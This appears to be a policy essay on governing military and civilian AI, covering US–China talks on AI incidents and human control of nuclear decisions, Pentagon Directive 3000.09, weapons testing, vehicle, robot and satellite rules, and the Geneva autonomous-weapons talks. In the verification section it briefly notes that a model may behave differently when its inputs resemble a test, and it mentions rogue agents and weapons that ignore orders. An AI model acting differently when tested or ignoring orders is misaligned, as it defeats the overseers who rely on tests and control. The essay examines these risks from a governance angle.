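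Washington has preferred to deal with Beijing directly. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The two governments had not publicly defined an "incident" before they met again in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Without such reports, a government would not know about a rogue agent and so could not warn the other.

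After a meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

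Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons, but its requirement is weaker, since a person who approves a list of 200 targets with one click counts as "involved". Bessent also did not define a "major" operation.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it. None of the declaration's four points, listed in HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, is about AI.

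| Commitment | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Government policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint affirmation |
| US law, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision, by positive action | Policy set by Congress |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command system | Non-binding resolution |
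| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major" military operations | Bessent's spoken account |

### Why promises are hard to check

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

A model's weights give no outside sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or obey an order not to launch, as Help Net Security points out. Testing gives limited assurance, because the model may behave differently when its inputs resemble a test. An inspector could confirm that two copies of the weights are identical, but not that the approved copy is the one connected to the warning system.

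Even if inspectors fully understood a model's weights, they could not tell from them whether people are in control, because that also depends on the connections and procedures around the model. Inspectors would have to examine those too, but no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how it transmits launch orders.

Help Net Security suggests monitoring computing power, since training a large model uses a lot of it and leaves traces. Monitoring might reveal a big new military training project, but it would probably miss a small classifier for radar data or a civilian model that an army had adapted with little extra training.

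The same article concludes that verification must work before any agreement can rest on it. That is right for a treaty under which cheating would bring a large advantage, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. But a government has its own reasons not to let a faulty machine start a nuclear war, so it may keep a promise of human control even if nobody can check. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on many other nuclear or AI questions.

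That shared interest has a limit, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, which could send launch orders if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Former Soviet officers have said that a crew in a bunker still had to act, but outsiders could not have confirmed the crew's role.

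### What a fail-safe review would examine

A government can check its own systems through a fail-safe review without giving a rival access to them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines such a review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind older reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them.

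Reviewers would first need to trace where AI output enters the flow of information, including at points far from the launch system. The false report about the Chinese ship reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report. Suppose a similar report wrongly claimed that a rival was preparing its missiles, and leaders raised their estimate of the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000. The satellite alarm in the earlier example would then imply a 91% chance of attack instead of 1%, even though the warning system itself used no AI.

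They could also replay the alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 to crews with and without the AI tools, and count how often each group recognised that the alarm was false. If crews with AI were faster but accepted more false alarms, the extra minute would not be worth having. The reviewers should check that satellite and radar readings still reach officers by separate routes, and that a crew can finish its assessment in time with the AI switched off. Each new version of a model would need the same tests.

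Much of the review's result would have to stay secret, because a list of weaknesses in a warning system would help an attacker. A government could still disclose that it had carried out the review, who led it and which decisions it reserves for people. The UN resolution calls on nuclear powers to share this kind of information voluntarily.

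## Who must approve a system before it is used

Approval before use decides whether a system enters service, while a fail-safe review checks one that is already in service. Once the system is operating, a regulator or commander can supervise, restrict or withdraw it, and after an accident a court can hold someone liable. Waymo, for example, needs a permit to carry passengers without a driver in California, NHTSA can press it to recall its software, and an injured passenger can sue.

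Strong liability can partly make up for weak approval requirements. American carmakers can sell new models without government approval, in part because a dangerous car leads to recalls and lawsuits. Victims of a weapon have far less recourse, because American courts rarely hear claims from foreign civilians harmed in combat, and a contractor that built a weapon to the government's specifications usually has a legal defence. The decision to field a weapon therefore matters more than the decision to sell a car.

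A hosted chatbot usually needs no government permission, so putting a model into a machine tends to add an approver, though many of these approvers never examine the model.

| System | Who approves it before use | Main proof | Does anyone outside the maker examine the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon, US | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless it is exempt | Realistic tests and a legal review | Yes |
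| Robotaxi, US federal rules | Nobody; the manufacturer certifies the car | Compliance with standards for brakes, lights and so on | Not before use |
| Robotaxi, California | State agencies | The company's own tests and certification | Partly |
| Automated car, UN rules | A national authority | Physical tests and an audit of safety documents | Yes |
| Industrial robot, EU | Usually the manufacturer | A risk assessment | Only for some safety functions |
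| Imaging satellite, US | Separate agencies for radio, imaging and launch | Details of orbit, debris and camera | Rarely |

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous.

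The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about an earlier version. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon. A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic mode for an hour may satisfy the rule without assessing any of the missiles the gun shoots down.

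Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs one senior approval before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that:

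- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions;
- trained operators understand the controls and can switch functions off;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- someone is monitoring for changes in conditions, data or use that could cause failures;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. A test against an inventive enemy might have exposed the flaw in the detection system that missed Marines under a cardboard box. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research, and requires only "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks, since a weapon that never fired would avoid them all but be useless.

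Updates are a weak point because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. Even a small change can matter, as Waymo found when an update to its cars' predictions made some of them pass stopped school buses. The directive requires tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, but testers will find only the faults they think to look for.

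### Which weapons skip the senior review

The directive's categories lead to different treatment for systems that may use very similar software.

| System | How the directive classifies it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that keeps following a vehicle its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode against missiles | Supervised defence of a crewed vessel | No |
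| Orbital interceptor that fires without a person approving each shot | Autonomous | Probably, because the exemption covers bases and vehicles, not whole countries |
| Software that ranks 200 possible targets | Not a weapon | No |

The two drones could look identical, but the first would need both senior approvals if an update gave it a search mode.

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon issued the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The review therefore had no track record, though the prospect of it may still have discouraged designers from proposing weapons that would require it.

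Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises another gap, which lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the review for urgent military need. A waiver can save lives if troops have no other protection. However, urgent needs are most common in wartime, when an untested weapon is also most likely to face an enemy trying to make it fail.

### Orders to move faster

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" military (quoted in KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). It sets a target of putting new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Thirty days is long enough to run 3,000 test prompts through a model that summarises reports. Testing a weapon in 3,000 realistic engagements in that time would mean running 100 a day, so the target makes much more sense for office software than for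 weapons.

The strategy also requires the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused to accept. The clause removes a supplier's say over particular uses and leaves approval to the Pentagon. It does not make unlawful uses legal, but a lawful use can still be unreliable because the laws of war set no maximum error rate for a model.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that Directive 3000.09 be updated by 3 September and reviewed annually after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. One stated aim of the update is AI that respects the chain of command. That would help against weapons that ignore orders, but not against weapons that follow orders and misidentify their target, for example by mistaking a lorry for a rocket launcher.

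According to Mondaq, Trump's memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. A supplier that doubts its model is reliable enough for a weapon now has a financial reason not to say so.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the document foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be accurate, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems in the doctrine. The 2023 directive would not prevent the shift to human monitoring, since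 it never required a human in the loop.

### Who tests the weapons

Congress created an independent Pentagon office for operational testing in 1983, after years in which the armed services had largely judged their own weapons. Realistic tests can save lives and money. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, after spending about $1.8 billion on it, because tests showed it was little better than existing weapons.

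In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He argued that the office duplicated work the services already did, but an independent check has to repeat some of that work, because a service that has promoted a weapon for ten years has reason to interpret its test results generously. The directive also gives the office much of the work on autonomous weapons, including setting test standards and approving test plans for major programmes.

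An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that other checks are weak too. KJZZ reports that the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The unit that teaches the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

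Ten projects are too few to generalize to the other 290, and some were at an early stage. But the senior review requires monitoring, so it would be worrying if anyone about to field an autonomous weapon answered "don't know".

The Pentagon's testing plans may bring buyers and testers closer together. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and by 2 December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate bill that would give a similar robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Such a command could then decide whether the drones it wanted had passed.

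MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt promise new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They want the military to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in large numbers. Combat is the most realistic test, but a failure there can kill people and may go unrecorded.

### Legal reviews and British practice

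Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each government reviews its own weapons, and very few publish the results.

Legal reviewers ask, for example, whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The answers may hold for decades for a rifle, but if a weapon uses a model to recognise targets, they depend on how well the model performs in particular terrain and weather, and an update can change them. Reviewers therefore need good test results as much as knowledge of treaties.

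Britain is a party to the protocol, and defence ministry lawyers conduct its reviews. In its 2022 policy, Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a standard about as flexible as the American one. Rules from November 2024 also require the ministry's AI teams to assess risks and name the people responsible.

Britain's main critics on this point are in its own parliament, where a House of Lords committee complained in December 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined. A broad definition might have limited weapons Britain already uses. But without a definition, outsiders can hardly check Britain's claim that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The American directive is clearer because its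 definitions and exemptions are public.

### Cars and robots

US federal standards cover a car's brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether software can drive. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the standards. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, such as robotaxis without a steering wheel. Otherwise, it mostly acts after sale, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

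California requires a company to get a permit from the motor vehicle department before it operates driverless cars, and another from the utilities commission before it carries passengers. The company must certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied they are safe. In 2025 the department proposed requiring a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only show that the injury rate was below about 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Test miles can reveal obvious problems, but the argument for safety has to come mainly from the safety case. California can also withdraw its permission, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

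Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, including most of Europe and Japan, have a government authority approve each type of car before sale. Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h while a driver stays ready to take over. The system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could foresee and prevent. The manufacturer must pass physical tests and an audit of its safety documents. In January 2026 a UN working party backed a draft regulation for cars that need no driver. The draft adds requirements for a safety case and for reports on how the cars perform on the road.

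The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, applies from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess a machine if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm before it hits someone.

Suppose a vision-language model moves the arm, and a simple laser scanner cuts the power when a person comes close. The scanner performs the safety function, so the manufacturer would not need an outside assessment of the model on that ground. This is reasonable if the scanner covers every serious hazard, but the scanner would not stop the model from pouring the wrong chemical into a tank. The phrase "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. If it covers only systems that keep learning in use, a frozen model could be exempt from outside assessment even where it performs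 the safety function.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as policing and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Satellites and the military exclusion

In the United States, the communications regulator licenses a satellite's radio link and checks the operator's plans for limiting debris. NOAA, the ocean and atmosphere agency, licenses cameras that image the Earth, and the aviation regulator licenses the launch. None of these agencies routinely tests an onboard model. An operator would probably not need new approval to change the prompt in a system like NAVI-Orbital, though software that controlled thrusters might raise questions about collision risk.

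Imaging law was not written with satellites that delete their own images in mind. An American operator must offer other governments the unprocessed images of their territory on reasonable terms. If an onboard model keeps only a list of detected ships, there may be no images left to offer. Under a 1972 liability treaty, the launching state pays for damage on the Earth's surface regardless of fault, but pays for damage to another satellite only if someone was at fault. Proving fault would be hard if a model had chosen the manoeuvre and there was no record of why.

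The AI Act could in principle apply to AI in satellites, but it excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so each government sets its own rules for its armed forces.

The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use systems. For example, a European company's satellite might run one model that detects vehicles, and the company might sell the results to both a road agency and an army.

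| Arrangement | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| One model, offered to both customers | Yes to the company's product, but not to the army's own use of it |
| A separate version, supplied only to the army | No |
| The army's version, later lent to a flood rescue service | Yes, from the time of the civilian use |

The satellite, camera, chip and perhaps even the weights could be the same in all three cases, but the legal position changes with the purpose. The company could therefore avoid the Act for its military customer by supplying a separate version, even if both versions made the same errors.

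But the company would probably have few duties under the Act, since counting lorries for a road agency is unlikely to be a high-risk use. A stricter military exclusion would therefore do little to make this satellite safer. The bigger gap is that neither the satellite licence nor the AI Act requires anyone to measure how often the model is wrong before an army acts on its results.

### The UN talks in Geneva

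Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

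The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument, and government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes the talks as a collapse. They did not produce the treaty mandate that most countries wanted, but they did produce the CCW's first commitment to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons.

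The main positions differ on what needs a new rule:

- **The United States and Russia** have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. Washington has preferred voluntary commitments.
- **China** proposed in 2022 to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its definition included weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that keep learning by themselves, so few real weapons would meet it.
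- **The Red Cross** wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service, but a drone that hunts soldiers could not.

According to Anews, the Red Cross also cites an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. That is more than the 100 or so that wanted binding rules soon, probably because a state can support "an instrument" without wanting a treaty.

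Bot Mutiny repeats the Guardian's point that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is right about weapons themselves, though a 2003 protocol obliges states to clear unexploded munitions after a war. The CCW can act before a weapon becomes common, as it did when it agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but those lasers mattered much less to armies than drones do now.

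Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate without the countries that object. InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, reports that some observers and former officers want governments to prepare for this. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines came about this way. Most of the world joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European countries near Russia have since withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some sales and uses, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them.

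### Does slow approval cost lives?

Commanders who want faster approval can cite the January 2024 drone attack that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jammers within weeks, so a defence that takes two years to approve may be out of date when it arrives. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate slow procedures against such a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

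The memo behind that statement tells approvers to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must accept relevant evidence from other services and grant interim approvals where tests show a low or manageable risk. Lawyers should generally complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

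Reusing test results is sensible when two bases have the same equipment and face the same threat. It is harder to defend the memo's requirement that an official who refuses a request sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If approving takes less effort, a busy official has a reason to approve even when the evidence is weak.

Testers can respond by citing the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which also killed three people, all of them allied airmen. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has also urged caution. An analyst at his command produced the false report about the Chinese ship. He said troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

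Whether a commander should use an automatic defence now or wait for more testing depends on the place as well as the weapon. Suppose the system would save two lives a month at a base under attack, so six more people would die during three more months of testing. If the tests cut the chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board from 5% to 1%, they would also save six lives on average. The commander should take the system now at a remote base with no civilian flights nearby, but wait for the tests at a quiet base beside an airport.

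An interim approval for the remote base alone would suit both sides, provided someone records the system's errors there before the airport base receives it. Three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey could not confirm this kind of monitoring.
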